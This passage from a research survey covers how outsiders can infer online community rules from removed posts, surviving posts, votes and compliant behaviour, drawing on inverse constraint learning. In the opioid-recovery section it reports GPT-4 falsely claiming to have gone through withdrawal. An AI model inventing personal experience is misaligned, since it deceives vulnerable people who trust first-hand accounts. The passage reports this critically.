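The rarity of harmful posts explains only part of the drop. Gemini's recall also fell, from 0.97 on the labelled posts to 0.67 on the random ones, and a change in the share of harmful posts can't cause that by itself. The posts Bluesky had caught were probably the more obvious ones. A test that takes all its violations from past enforcement has the same weakness, because it leaves out the kinds that moderators tend to miss.

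### From a prediction to a stated rule

A rule must be stated in words before moderators can publish it or newcomers can follow it. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a group's judgement can be put into words. Their 42 tasks include predicting which posts moderators remove from joke and fiction subreddits.

For each task, several programs propose criteria by comparing texts that had different outcomes. A program checks simple criteria, such as length, and a language model scores the texts on the rest. One predictor uses only these scores, while another also uses the text. If the second does better, the text contains useful information that the criteria miss. The search might have overlooked good criteria, so the researchers estimate the value of the missing ones from how often the last round of the search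 still found something new.

In humour, creative writing and peer review, the stated criteria captured 61 to 85 percent of the shared preference, compared with at least 85 percent in coding, mathematics, journalism and law. These ranges cover prizes and readers' votes as well as removals, so they are only a rough guide to moderation. The criteria tended to capture less of the preference where more people took part in the judgement, so a large team's standard may be harder to write down than a single moderator's.

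The criteria can still correlate with removals without being the moderators' reasons for them. Spangher and colleagues try to screen out such criteria, for instance by checking whether a criterion just reflects something outside the text, such as the time of posting. They don't ask the moderators whether the criteria match their own reasons.

Even criteria that predict removals perfectly may fit more than one rule. On r/fantasyfootball, the telltale phrases fit a ban on asking for advice about one's own team anywhere in the subreddit. They also fit the written rule, which forbids "individual threads" about a user's own team and so may allow the same questions in a shared thread. Kim and colleagues' data doesn't record what kind of thread a comment came from, so no classifier trained on it could show which rule the moderators were applying.

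## Learning rules from surviving posts alone

Surviving posts may reveal a norm that nobody breaks, and that therefore never leads to a removal, through what is missing from them. If most television forums are full of spoilers and one has none, that forum may well have a norm against them. Surviving posts are also much easier to collect than removals. However, it is hard to tell whether a kind of post is missing because the community forbids it or because nobody there wanted to write it.

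### Gold's theorem

In 1967, E. Mark Gold published a theorem about learners that see only correct examples. Such a learner reads sentences from an unknown language and guesses after each one which language it is. It succeeds if it eventually guesses the right language and never changes its guess. Gold proved that no learner can succeed for every language in a family that includes all the finite languages and at least one infinite one.

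The same problem arises with a rule about length. Suppose some communities limit posts to 100 characters, others to 200, and so on without end, while one community has no limit. The learner sees only permitted posts from one of these communities, and every permitted post turns up sooner or later. A cautious learner always guesses the lowest limit that fits the posts so far. It will find any limit that exists, but in the community without a limit it will keep raising its guess forever. A bolder learner might decide at some point that there is no limit, but if the limit is actually 300, no later post will prove it wrong.

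No compromise between the two works either. Someone who wanted to mislead the learner could show it posts of up to 100 characters until it guessed a limit of 100, then posts of up to 200 until it guessed 200, and so on. The learner has to make each of these guesses eventually, or it would fail in the community that has that limit. It would therefore never settle on an answer in the community with no limit.

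Access to removed posts would solve the problem. The learner could assume there was no length limit until moderators removed a post for being too long, then lower its estimate whenever they removed a shorter one for the same reason.

Gold's standard is stricter than most outsiders need. The learner has to succeed even if someone arranges the posts to mislead it, and it doesn't use how often each kind of post appears. But its task is easier than that of someone studying Reddit in one way, because it sees only permitted posts, while Reddit's surviving posts include many violations.

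### The size principle

When posts arrive more or less at random, their frequencies are informative. Suppose posts are equally likely to have any length up to the limit, and ten posts in a row have at most 150 characters. A limit of 150 guarantees this result, while under a limit of 300 its probability is 1 in 2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. The ten posts therefore favour the lower limit by 1,024 to 1. In general, if a hypothesis *h* permits |*h*| equally likely posts, and these include the *n* posts observed, then

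P(*n* posts | *h*) = (1/|*h*|)ⁿ.

The advantage of the smallest permitted set that fits the evidence grows exponentially with the number of examples. The psychologists Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths call this the size principle.

The principle assumes that the examples come from the permitted set, as surviving posts do if moderators remove everything else. It doesn't apply if an outsider copies every post before moderation in a community whose members ignore the limit. Even if all the copied posts are short, their length is no evidence about which limit applies, because members would have written the same posts under either one.

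Psychologists have used the size principle to explain how people learn rules, though mostly from examples of violations. *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, by Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, applies it to subtle moral distinctions. In their experiments, which *Learning social rules* (2016) summarises, some participants saw only violations in which a person's action caused a bad outcome. These participants extended the rule to similar actions, but not to cases where someone failed to prevent the outcome. A rule against causing harm forbids fewer things than a rule against causing or allowing it, so the size principle favours the narrower rule when every example is an action.

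However, participants inferred the narrower rule from a single example, even though one example should give it only a modest advantage. Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, suggest that people have already learned that most rules concern actions and expect the next one to do so too. An outsider who has studied many subreddits brings similar expectations to a new one.

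Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, tested the size principle by varying how surprising the examples were. They showed 480 adults an island, usually inhabited by two invented groups. About 35 percent of each group wore a ribbon. A video identified four ribbon-wearers, all from the same group, as breaking a rule. If the rule covered everyone and the four were a random sample of violators, the probability that all four came from a group making up 20 percent of the island would be 0.2⁴, or 0.0016. For a group making up 80 percent, it would be 0.41.

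Participants who saw four violators from the smaller group applied the rule to the other group 28 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent when the violators came from the larger group. They therefore took group size into account, but less than the calculation implies they should, since 0.0016 corresponds to odds of 625 to 1 in favour of the narrow rule. In a second study with 120 children, seven- and eight-year-olds also used the group sizes, while five- and six-year-olds tended to apply the rule to everyone.

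All of this depends on a fair sample of violations. If a subreddit's filter checks only new accounts, its removed memes will come mostly from newcomers even though the rule against memes covers everyone.

### How much a gap proves

The same reasoning shows how strongly a gap in the surviving posts supports a rule. Suppose that, without a rule, a share *p* of a community's posts would contain a certain kind of content. If posts are independent, the probability that *n* of them all lack it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the community has a rule that members or moderators enforce perfectly, the probability is 1. Finding none of the content therefore favours the rule by a factor of

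(1 / (1 − *p*))ⁿ.

This is the size principle, with the size of the permitted set measured as 1 − *p*, its share of all the posts that members would otherwise write.

| Share *p* without a rule | Expected number in 10,000 posts | Evidence for the rule if 10,000 posts contain none | Posts needed for evidence of 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10 | 22,000 to 1 | 3,000 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 30,000 |
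| 0.00001 | 0.1 | 1.1 to 1 | 300,000 |

Ten thousand posts can thus be overwhelming evidence of a rule or almost none. The odds of a rule depend on both the ratio and how plausible the rule was beforehand. Starting odds of 1 to 1,000 rise to about 22 to 1 in the first row and hardly change in the last.

An outsider can't estimate *p* from the surviving posts, because it describes what members would have written without the rule. Suppose one Reddit post in 1,000 mentions firearms. On a knitting forum, the share might be one in 100,000 even if nobody minded the subject. An outsider who used the figure for all of Reddit would then calculate the evidence for a rule as 22,000 to 1 when it was only 1.1 to 1.

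Perfect enforcement is also a poor description of most moderation. If moderators remove a share *r* of violations, and members post as many as they would without a rule, the share of violations among the survivors is

*p*(1 − *r*) / (1 − *pr*).

Let *p* be the fraction of submitted posts that would break a suspected rule. If the rule exists and moderators remove a tenth of violations, which is close to what Park, Seering and Bernstein estimated for large subreddits, the fraction among surviving posts is about 0.9*p*. With *p* at 0.001, an outsider who reads 10,000 surviving posts should expect about ten such posts if there is no rule and nine if there is one. Even if the outsider knew *p* exactly, they would need to read about 400,000 posts before the shortfall reached two standard deviations. If their estimate of *p* is a tenth too high, the same shortfall will appear in a community that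 has no rule.

A large gap must therefore come mostly from posts that members never wrote, or from filters that catch nearly every case. So surviving posts are most useful for learning the passive norms that removals don't reveal, as long as the outsider can find a baseline elsewhere.

Each possible baseline has a weakness. The community's own posts from before it adopted a rule cover the right subjects, but its membership may have changed since. Comparing similar communities would reveal norms that only some of them hold, but would miss macro norms, which they all share. Posts copied before moderation include what moderators later removed, but not what members decided not to write.

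### Ranking replies by how typical they are

Instead of looking for gaps, a program can learn what members usually write and treat anything similar as acceptable. Gerard and Volkova (2026), in *Density-Guided Response Optimization*, do this for replies to posts. They first use a language model to turn each post and reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. For a new post, the program finds the 150 most similar earlier ones and collects the replies to them. It then scores a candidate reply *x* by how close it lies to those replies:

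score(*x*) = log [ (1/*m*) Σⱼ K(*x*, *x*ⱼ) ].

Here *x*ⱼ is one of the *m* collected replies, and K is highest when the two embeddings coincide and falls towards zero as they move apart. The sum therefore measures the density of earlier replies around the candidate. A reply that offers sources may score well under a history question but badly under a plea for comfort.

Gerard and Volkova tested the method on the Stanford Human Preferences benchmark, which contains pairs of replies to the same Reddit post. Readers' votes determine which reply in each pair counts as preferred. The program picked the reply with the higher density, without using the votes. For comparison, the researchers also measured density without regard to the subject of the post, and tested a model trained on labelled preferences. Random guessing would be right half the time.

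| Subreddit | Density, any post | Density, similar posts | Trained on preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/askhr | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| r/askbaking | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| r/askculinary | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| r/askhistorians | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| r/changemyview | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| r/asksocialscience | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| r/asksciencefiction | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.72 |

Density among similar posts was right 57 to 72 percent of the time, with an average of 64 percent. The trained model was right 65 to 80 percent of the time, with an average of 72 percent, so density achieved almost two-thirds of the trained model's improvement over guessing. Density tended to be more accurate where the votes were more lopsided. It also needed little data, coming within 5 percent of its best accuracy with 50 training pairs on r/askhr and 1,450 on r/askhistorians.

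These results show that readers tend to prefer typical replies, but not that the program has learned what the community accepts. Gerard and Volkova describe the dense regions as places where accepted replies gather, with rejected ones in sparser areas, but their reference pool contained both the preferred and the less preferred replies. Being less preferred also doesn't make a reply forbidden, since it may be a good answer that happened to get fewer votes.

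Gerard and Volkova don't say whether the benchmark excluded replies that moderators had removed. Since Reddit replaces the text of removed comments, most of the replies were probably still up when someone collected them. Either way, the test doesn't measure whether removed replies lie in sparser regions than surviving ones.

They may well not. In the running example, moderators remove 9 percent of violations, so a cluster of violations would lose only about 9 percent of its density. A common kind of insult that usually survives could score higher than an unusual but excellent answer. Measuring density can reveal rare violations, but not whether a rule made them rare.

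The method also ranks replies when neither is good. In one of Gerard and Volkova's examples, members are discussing whether pharmacies can safely sell their own preparations of semaglutide, a weight-loss drug. One generated reply asks about the supposed shortage of the drug, and the other defines the keto diet. The method preferred the definition. Both replies were far from anything members had written, and differences in density between such replies are mostly noise.

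### Training a model on typical replies

Gerard and Volkova then used density to train language models through direct preference optimisation, a method that takes pairs of replies and makes a model more likely to produce the preferred one. People normally choose the preferred reply, but the researchers used density to choose it. On the Reddit benchmark, the resulting models reached a substantial part of the accuracy of models trained on real preferences.

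They mainly applied the method to communities where collecting preferences would be difficult or unethical: eating-disorder support groups on Reddit, Twitter and specialised forums, and Russian-language groups on the social network VKontakte that documented a war. Three language models compared the replies for relevance and for authenticity, meaning how well each reply matched the community's tone and style. On a sample of 200 cases, the language models agreed with the majority of three human experts 78 percent of the time.

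Replies from the density-trained model won 72 to 81 percent of comparisons with a general-purpose model, and 60 to 66 percent of those with a model that had examples from the community in its prompt. The most informative comparison is with a model that had simply learned to imitate the community's posts, since both had the same data. Against that model, density training won only 54 to 58 percent. The lowest result was on the eating-disorder subreddits, at 53.8 percent with a margin of error of 3.1 points. (The paper's text gives 58.8 percent for this comparison, but its table of results has the lower figure.)

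Density training seems to make replies sound a little more like the community's own. But in an eating-disorder group, a reply can sound authentic and still encourage someone to starve. Gerard and Volkova acknowledge that their method would reproduce harmful norms and that people could manipulate it through coordinated engagement or voting. They recommend it for analysis and don't consider it ready for deployment without further safeguards.

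### Learning from upvotes

Unlike density, votes distinguish the surviving comments that readers liked from those they scrolled past. In *Uncovering the Internet's Hidden Values*, Goyal, Lambert and colleagues (2024) collected 16,000 comments from 80 subreddits, half from 2016 and half from 2022, leaving out any that moderators had removed or authors had deleted. Each comment's score (upvotes minus downvotes) was in the top 5 percent for its subreddit. The researchers gave GPT-4o each comment, the comment it answered and a description of the subreddit, and asked for up to three keywords explaining the high score.

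After merging similar keywords, they had 64 categories for 2016 and 72 for 2022. They called a value macro if it appeared in at least three-quarters of the subreddits. The macro values in 2016 were humour, being relatable and being concise, but only humour and being relatable qualified in 2022. Two annotators checked the keywords for 160 comments and found that 77 percent described something the comment exhibited.

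That check doesn't show that readers upvoted the comments for those reasons. GPT-4o looked for values only in high-scoring comments, and many ordinary comments are humorous or relatable too. To find out what readers reward, the researchers would have to extract keywords from low-scoring comments in the same way and compare the two sets of keywords.

They did make such a comparison for prosociality, which combines measures of support, agreement and politeness. More prosocial comments were less likely to score highly in 76 percent of the subreddits with a statistically significant result in 2016 and 82 percent in 2022, so an outsider who assumed that communities upvote kindness would usually be wrong.

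GPT-4o also judged that 135 of the comments did not deserve their high scores, most often because they contained offensive language or personal attacks. Some of these judgements may reflect the model's training more than the community's standards. Still, personal attacks break a macro norm, so voters can reward comments that moderators would have removed if they had seen them.

Goyal and colleagues see signs of a subreddit's written rules in the values that GPT-4o did not find there. For example, r/depression and r/Showerthoughts forbid giving advice, and GPT-4o did not find the value "guidance" in either. But this absence needs to be compared with how often subreddits lack the value in general. Guidance was a micro value, which means that at least 60 of the 80 subreddits lacked it in any given year. Two subreddits chosen at random would both lack it more than half the time, whatever their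 rules.

#### Predicting votes for comments nobody posted

A high score can also depend on when a comment appeared or what it was about. *ValueScope* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2024) tries to separate the effect of style from both. It covers 13 subreddits about gender, politics, science and finance, and six qualities: politeness, supportiveness, sarcasm, humour, formality and length. A language model rewrote each comment in five versions, for example from very toxic to very supportive, keeping its content the same. A second model, trained on real votes, then predicted the score each version would get under the same post and at the same time.

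The paper illustrates this with a comment that says "ty!". Rewriting it as "thank you" raises its formality from 0.2 to 0.4 and its predicted score from 2 to 5, so the three-point gain is attributed to the extra formality. Repeating this for thousands of comments gives a curve of expected approval against formality, which peaks at the level of formality the community supposedly likes best. By this measure, r/askscience prefers very supportive comments much more strongly than its parody, r/shittyaskscience, does.

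Comments on r/askscience are mostly serious and those on r/shittyaskscience mostly sarcastic, which makes them hard to compare directly. The rewriting solves this problem, but nobody ever posted the rewritten comments. If r/askscience has few surviving sarcastic comments, the model that predicts votes has few examples of how the subreddit's readers react to sarcasm. The removal classifiers had the same problem with comments unlike any in their training data. Even a correct curve would show only how approval rises and falls, not the point at which moderators step in.

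#### Comparing the best and worst replies

In *Follow the Rules (or Not)*, Mittal, Kasson and colleagues (2026) combined votes with other evidence about five subreddits for people recovering from opioid use. They chose the ten posts in each subreddit whose replies differed most in score, and took one high-scoring and one low-scoring reply to each post. Two researchers with experience in the field listed reasons readers might have preferred the higher-scoring reply, and an expert reviewed the lists. Separately, the team sorted the subreddits' 42 written rules and reviewed 61 articles about online health communities.

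The votes and the written rules both yielded norms against telling people what doses to take, using stigmatising language and giving replies that don't address the person's needs. The votes also suggested norms missing from the written rules, such as using simple language and sharing first-hand experience. But comparing replies did not reveal the written rule about respecting anonymity. The sample may have contained no bad example to compare with a good one, either because nobody asked for a stranger's name or because moderators had already removed such requests.

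The researchers already knew which reply had scored higher when they looked for reasons, and reasons are easy to find after the fact. They could have tested the norms by asking someone to predict which reply scored higher in new pairs, using only the list of norms. Fifty pairs is also a small sample for five communities.

The same study shows how a norm learned from surviving posts can be incomplete. When GPT-4 answered posts from these subreddits, about 30 percent of its replies conformed to the norm of sharing first-hand experience. In one, it claimed to have been through withdrawal. Members' votes show that they value such accounts, and they presumably also expect them to be true. But a pair of surviving replies would reveal that expectation only if readers had caught someone lying.

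### Comparing removals with survivors

The removal classifiers described earlier had F1 scores of roughly 0.7 to 0.8, and density ranked replies correctly 57 to 72 percent of the time. These results don't show that removals are the better source, because the classifiers predicted whether moderators removed a comment, while density predicted which of two replies readers liked more. The scales also differ. On a balanced test, flagging every comment gives an F1 score of 0.67, while guessing between two replies gives an accuracy of 0.50.

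A fair comparison would give the same task to two models, one trained on removed and surviving comments and the other on surviving comments alone, both starting from the same language model. The second model should be free to use every surviving comment, since their abundance is the main advantage of learning from them. The removals that Chandrasekharan and colleagues collected in 2016 and 2017 would be a good starting point, because Goyal and colleagues began with a dataset of all comments from the same 100 subreddits over most of the same period.

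The researchers would then take pairs of later comments that replied to the same parent comment, one removed and one still up, and count how often each model scored the removed comment worse. Some of the surviving comments would be violations that nobody had reviewed, so moderators should also judge both comments without knowing which had been removed. A second set of pairs, in which both comments survived but had different vote scores, would test how well each model predicted votes. Gerard and Volkova checked their density rankings only against votes, and Kim and colleagues checked their model's predictions only against removals, so neither study can show which source is better for which purpose.

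One case suggests that the two sources can disagree about the same subreddit. Goyal and colleagues found that all 80 subreddits, including r/science, valued humour in 2016. Yet r/science's moderators removed jokes, as the notice in Matias's experiment warned that year. Readers may have upvoted jokes before moderators removed them, or the surviving comments may have been serious answers that included a humorous remark. Someone who saw only the votes would advise a newcomer to be funny, and moderators might well remove the newcomer's comment.

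Which source is more useful depends on the kind of rule:

| Kind of rule | Removals | Surviving posts |
|---|---|---|
| Members break it and moderators fairly often notice, as with pornographic links | Good evidence | A small gap, hard to detect without a precise baseline |
| Members break it and moderators seldom notice, as with vulgar slurs | Few examples, outnumbered by similar survivors | Misleading, because violations look normal |
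| Nobody breaks it, as with spoilers on a considerate television forum | No evidence | A gap, if similar forums show what to expect |
| Readers like a style that moderators don't require, such as a supportive tone | Little evidence | Good evidence from votes |
| Moderators forbid something that readers enjoy, such as jokes on r/science | Good evidence | Misleading, because votes reward the violations that survive |

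Both sources also leave many kinds of post uncovered, and people tend to make different assumptions about those posts depending on which examples they have seen. In the experiments in *Unspoken Rules* (2018), participants who learned a set of prohibitions inferred that everything else was allowed, while those who learned a set of permissions inferred that everything else was forbidden. Participants who learned one of each still tended to assume that the rest was allowed, but less so if an action could cause harm.

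These inferences make sense when a teacher has chosen the examples to convey a rule. Nobody chose a subreddit's removed or surviving comments for that purpose. An outsider who studies only removals may therefore be too quick to assume that an unfamiliar kind of post is welcome, and one who studies only survivors may be too quick to assume that it is banned.

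## Inferring rules from compliant behaviour and from punishment

A topic may be missing from a community's surviving posts because a rule forbids it or because members aren't interested in it. Roboticists face the same ambiguity when they try to infer which places a driver must avoid from the places the driver never enters. They resolve it by assuming they already know what the driver wants. That assumption is much harder to justify for someone writing a comment, but it makes learning from compliance precise enough to calculate.

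### Inferring goals from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's goals from its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program starts with a reward function, which scores everything it might do, and searches for the behaviour with the highest total score. The inverse task starts with examples of behaviour, such as recordings of a skilled driver, and looks for a reward function under which that behaviour would score highest.

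Many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the simplest example, a function that scores everything as zero. It fits any behaviour because it ranks none above another. Other candidates are harder to rule out. For example, a member of a gardening forum who never mentions politics may find it boring or may fear having a post removed.

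A common remedy is the principle of maximum entropy, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues applied to this problem in 2008. Their method chooses the most even probability distribution over behaviours that matches the observed ones on average, for example in distance travelled. It gives a single answer and allows for agents who don't always choose the best option, but it still describes everything as a reward. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, 2018) point out that if a ban appears only as a penalty in the reward function, nobody can tell whether a driver made a detour to avoid the penalty or because the detour was attractive in itself.

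### Inferring prohibitions from a known goal

Inverse constraint learning takes the goal as known and infers what is forbidden. If a driver wants to arrive quickly but takes the long way round, something must have ruled out the short way. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that most methods assume a known reward because different combinations of rewards and constraints could otherwise explain the same behaviour.

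Scobee and Sastry turn this reasoning into a likelihood. Let *ξ* be a route, *R*(*ξ*) its total reward and *C* a set of forbidden places or actions. If *ξ* breaks *C*, its probability is zero. Otherwise,

P(*ξ* | *C*) = e^*R*(*ξ*) / *Z*(*C*),

where *Z*(*C*) is the sum of e^*R* over all the routes that *C* permits. Better routes are more likely, but worse ones remain possible. For several independent routes, the probabilities multiply.

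The observed routes and the rewards are fixed, so the choice of *C* affects the likelihood only through *Z*(*C*). The most likely constraint is therefore the one that rules out the most of what the agent would otherwise have done, without ruling out anything it did.

Taken literally, this would mean forbidding everything the agent never did. Scobee and Sastry avoid that by adding one simple constraint at a time, such as a ban on a single place or action. At each step, their algorithm picks the constraint that rules out the most remaining probability. It stops when the next constraint would barely improve the match between predicted and observed behaviour. This step-by-step search, called a greedy search, can miss the best combination of constraints, but it always rules out at least 63 percent as much probability as the best combination of the same size.

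### A six-step detour

Suppose an agent in the grid below wants to get from B1 to B5. It moves one cell at a time, never diagonally, visits no cell twice and can take at most six steps. It loses 2 points for each step. The straight route takes four steps, but the agent takes the six-step route marked with dots.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | • | • | • | |
| B | start | • | | • | goal |
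| C | | | | | |
| D | | | | | |

The agent has 21 possible routes, the straight one and 20 six-step detours. Ten detours go through row A and ten through row C. A detour scores 4 points less than the straight route, so the straight route is e⁴, or about 55, times as likely as any particular detour. If no cell is forbidden, the agent goes straight 73 percent of the time and takes the marked detour 1.3 percent of the time.

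| Forbidden cell | Probability of the routes ruled out | Probability of the marked detour | Compared with no rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.013 | 1 |
| B3 | 0.89 | 0.125 | 9.3 |
| C3 | 0.11 | 0.015 | 1.1 |
| A1 | 0.05 | 0.014 | 1.06 |
| Any cell in row D | 0 | 0.013 | 1 |

Forbidding B3 rules out the straight route and 12 of the detours. Eight equally good routes remain, so the marked route has a probability of one in eight. As a result, after a single trip, the algorithm ranks a ban on B3 first, with odds of 9.3 to 1 over no rule.

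No six-step route reaches row D, however, so the agent would have stayed away whether or not its cells were forbidden. The ratio is exactly 1 and would remain so after a thousand more trips. Similarly, an outsider who sees no posts about firearms on a knitting forum learns almost nothing about whether the forum bans them, because members would rarely post about firearms anyway.

The second step of the search shows how easily it can infer a rule that doesn't exist. Four of the eight remaining routes use row C, and all four pass through C2, C3 and C4. Forbidding any one of these cells would double the probability of the marked detour. If the agent makes five trips by the same route, the odds in favour of a second forbidden cell rise to 32 to 1, although the data can't show which of the three it is. But the agent may just have a habit of going round by the top. One trip through row C would rule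 out all three cells.

Scobee and Sastry saw both kinds of error in their tests. In a simulated nine-by-nine grid with 100 demonstrations, the algorithm found some constraints but missed others, including a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal lay to the right, so hardly any agent would have made that move anyway. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a lenient stopping rule, the algorithm also inferred bans on many things that were allowed.

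The researchers then recorded 16 volunteers walking round an obstacle on a floor. They had first recorded people crossing the same space without the obstacle, to learn what the walkers wanted. The algorithm correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle, but it also wrongly inferred obstacles in three free cells. The recordings without the obstacle served as a baseline, as a subreddit's posts from before it adopted a rule might.

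### What compliant behaviour leaves open

Chou and colleagues' method supports firmer conclusions because it assumes that the demonstrator took the best permitted route, or came within a known margin of it. Any better route must then break a rule. In the example, the only better route is the straight one. The agent visited B2 and B4 on the way, so those cells are permitted and B3 must be forbidden.

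A slightly different detour would have revealed less. If the agent had gone up at once and walked the whole length of row A, it would have visited none of B2, B3 and B4. The outsider would know only that at least one of them is forbidden, which leaves seven possible combinations.

In Chou and colleagues' example, a five-by-five grid contains a U-shaped forbidden region. Each of the 25 cells may be safe or forbidden, which gives about 33.6 million possibilities. Four demonstrations show that some cells are safe, which reduces the possibilities to 256. Taking into account the shorter routes that the demonstrators didn't take reduces them to three. No further demonstration can separate those three, because no task has a shorter route through just one of the two doubtful cells.

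They also prove that compliant routes can reveal only the outer shell of a forbidden region, one step deep. Any route into the interior has to cross the shell, so a ban on the shell is enough to explain why nobody enters the interior. Similarly, if members always stop an escalating argument before the first insult, their restraint doesn't show whether the community has a separate rule against threats.

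#### Places from which failure is inevitable

Even the boundary such methods find may be in the wrong place. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) shows that these methods generally recover the states from which breaking the rule has become inevitable, not just the states that break it. Engineers call this larger set a backward reachable tube.

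A car heading for a wall at 20 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 5 metres per second every second, needs 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. The rule forbids only hitting the wall, but a competent driver will never be closer than 40 metres at that speed. Someone who studied competent drivers would therefore infer a rule against driving that fast within 40 metres of the wall. If the brakes were twice as good, they would infer a limit of 20 metres, even though the actual rule was the same.

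The proof relies on the fact that a driver who avoids the wall must also avoid every state from which a crash is unavoidable. The best behaviour is therefore the same whether the rule forbids only the crash or all of those states too, so data from compliant drivers can't show which rule applies. Qadri and colleagues also assume that the demonstrations cover everything a compliant driver might do.

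They tested the result on agile and sluggish versions of a simulated car steering round a circular obstacle, with about 200 pairs of starting points and destinations. The learned forbidden region closely matched the obstacle for the agile car and was noticeably larger for the sluggish one. Both regions resembled the sets that the theory predicts. Applying the sluggish car's constraint to the agile car would make it needlessly cautious.

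Something similar may happen with cautious posters. Suppose a subreddit forbids insults but allows criticism, and some members know that they can't criticise anyone without becoming rude. They avoid criticism altogether, and an outsider who reads only their posts will infer a ban on criticism. More tactful members would leave a smaller gap. (A heated topic makes an insult likely instead of inevitable, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply, but people who dislike risk will keep an even greater distance.)

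Qadri and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, a way to remove the margin. An outsider could infer a constraint from several vehicles that handle differently, counting only the region that all of them avoid as forbidden. On a forum, this would mean comparing members with different levels of skill. If regulars criticise freely and newcomers don't, the newcomers are probably being careful. But the same pattern would appear if a moderator treated regulars more leniently.

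### Learning without unsafe data

Many earlier methods need examples of forbidden behaviour, or an agent that sometimes breaks the rule while trying things out. *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, October 2026) describes a method that learns a constraint from compliant demonstrations alone.

The program first learns from the demonstrations how the vehicle or robot responds to its controls. It then looks for evidence of a constraint. If the expert made the best permitted choice, no nearby alternative should be both allowed and better. So if a small change of course would have earned more reward, a constraint probably ruled it out.

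The second kind of evidence comes from simulated alternatives. The program takes a short stretch of a demonstration, changes the actions at random and predicts the outcome, including later rewards. If an alternative would have earned more reward than the expert did, the program labels it a violation. Zhang and colleagues prove that these labels are correct if the expert's behaviour is the best possible and the predictions are accurate. Neither condition holds exactly in practice, so the program trains on the simulated violations but does not treat any single one as proof.

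In four simulated mazes, each method's score was the area shared by the forbidden region it learned and the true one, divided by the total area the two covered. A perfect match would score 1. The new method averaged 0.71, against 0.43 for ICSDICE, the main earlier method that works from stored data. ICSDICE had also received extra examples that could include violations.

They then used the learned constraints to train controllers for five simulated robots. The new method's controllers broke the true constraint in 35 to 97 percent fewer time steps than those based on ICSDICE. These controllers earned more reward than ICSDICE's on two of the robots, but on the other three the extra safety reduced their reward.

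A similar method for a forum would look for posts that members never wrote, even though writing them would have benefited them. If readers of r/science would give a joke more votes than a serious answer, and regulars who want votes still don't joke, the absence of jokes suggests a rule against them. The outsider would need to predict accurately how readers would have voted. As with the rewritten comments in *ValueScope*, that prediction is least reliable for the kinds of comment that hardly anyone posts.

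### How posters differ from demonstrators

All these methods depend on knowing the agent's goal, and a modest error about it can remove most of the evidence for a rule. Suppose the agent in the grid enjoys the view from row A enough to make up for the two extra steps. The marked detour is then a fairly natural choice even without a rule, and the odds in favour of a ban on B3 fall from 9.3:1 to 2.7:1. An outsider who didn't know that the agent enjoys the view would still calculate 9.3:1.

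Posters may want attention, help, company or to win an argument, and what one person wants may change from day to day. This variety can help us infer rules. Chou and colleagues look for constraints shared by demonstrations of different tasks, because a single goal is less likely to explain what all the demonstrations avoid. If people who come to r/science to show off and people who come to learn both avoid joking, a rule becomes a better explanation than a shared taste for seriousness.

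Posters also break rules, and some violations survive in any large community. In Scobee and Sastry's method, a single trip through B3 gives a ban on B3 a likelihood of zero, however many detours the agent made before. The method would therefore reject a correct rule after one surviving violation.

A softer version replaces the yes-or-no test with a number between 0 and 1 for how permissible an action is. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) presents the likelihood in this form. A value of 0.1 for B3 makes every route through it a tenth as likely relative to the others. If an agent goes round B3 on nine trips and straight through it on the tenth, those trips are more than a million times as probable under this soft ban as under no rule. But the calculation again uses the agent's known dislike of extra steps, without which the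 nine detours might just reflect a preference.

The third difference is that posters don't know all the rules. A robotics researcher can usually assume that an expert driver knows where the obstacles are, but members of r/ChangeMyView badly underestimated how often moderators enforced Rule 1. People who underestimate how often a rule is enforced post things that moderators would remove, and people who overestimate it leave out things that moderators would allow. What people avoid posting is therefore evidence of what they believe the rules are. A researcher studying members' standards may want that evidence, but it can be a poor guide to enforcement.

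Inferred rules are also hard to check. Liu, Luo and colleagues note that nobody knows the exact constraints real drivers follow, so their benchmark gives simulated experts constraints the researchers wrote. For a subreddit's unwritten rules, there is no known correct list to compare the inferred rules against.

### Learning from a supervisor's silence

Unlike these methods, moderation involves a second party who watches and occasionally steps in. The closest formal match comes from research on human supervisors of self-driving vehicles. *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot car that drives itself while a person watches. When the car no longer drives well enough, the person takes over, steers it back to safety and returns control.

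The program learns a cost *Q* for every combination of situation and action, and compares it with a fixed threshold *B*. It uses each episode in three ways:

- While the supervisor is silent, the car's actions count as good enough, so *Q* should be at most *B*.
- The car's last actions before a takeover count as bad, so *Q* should be above *B*.
- During the takeover, the supervisor's action should have a lower *Q* than any alternative.

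The program has to decide how far back the bad part began. Spencer and colleagues chose the last 15 steps, about three metres of driving, because the car planned 15 steps ahead and the mistake was usually already in motion by then. An outsider faces the same problem when moderators lock a thread. The last comment before the lock may be harmless, and the quarrel may have started ten comments earlier.

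They tested the method on a one-tenth-scale car that had to make a sharp right turn. The table shows how much driving the car needed before it reliably avoided collisions, and how jerky its steering was at the end of training. The jerkiness of a human driver's steering was 0.0114.

| Learning method | Samples from the supervisor | All samples | Jerkiness |
|---|---|---|---|
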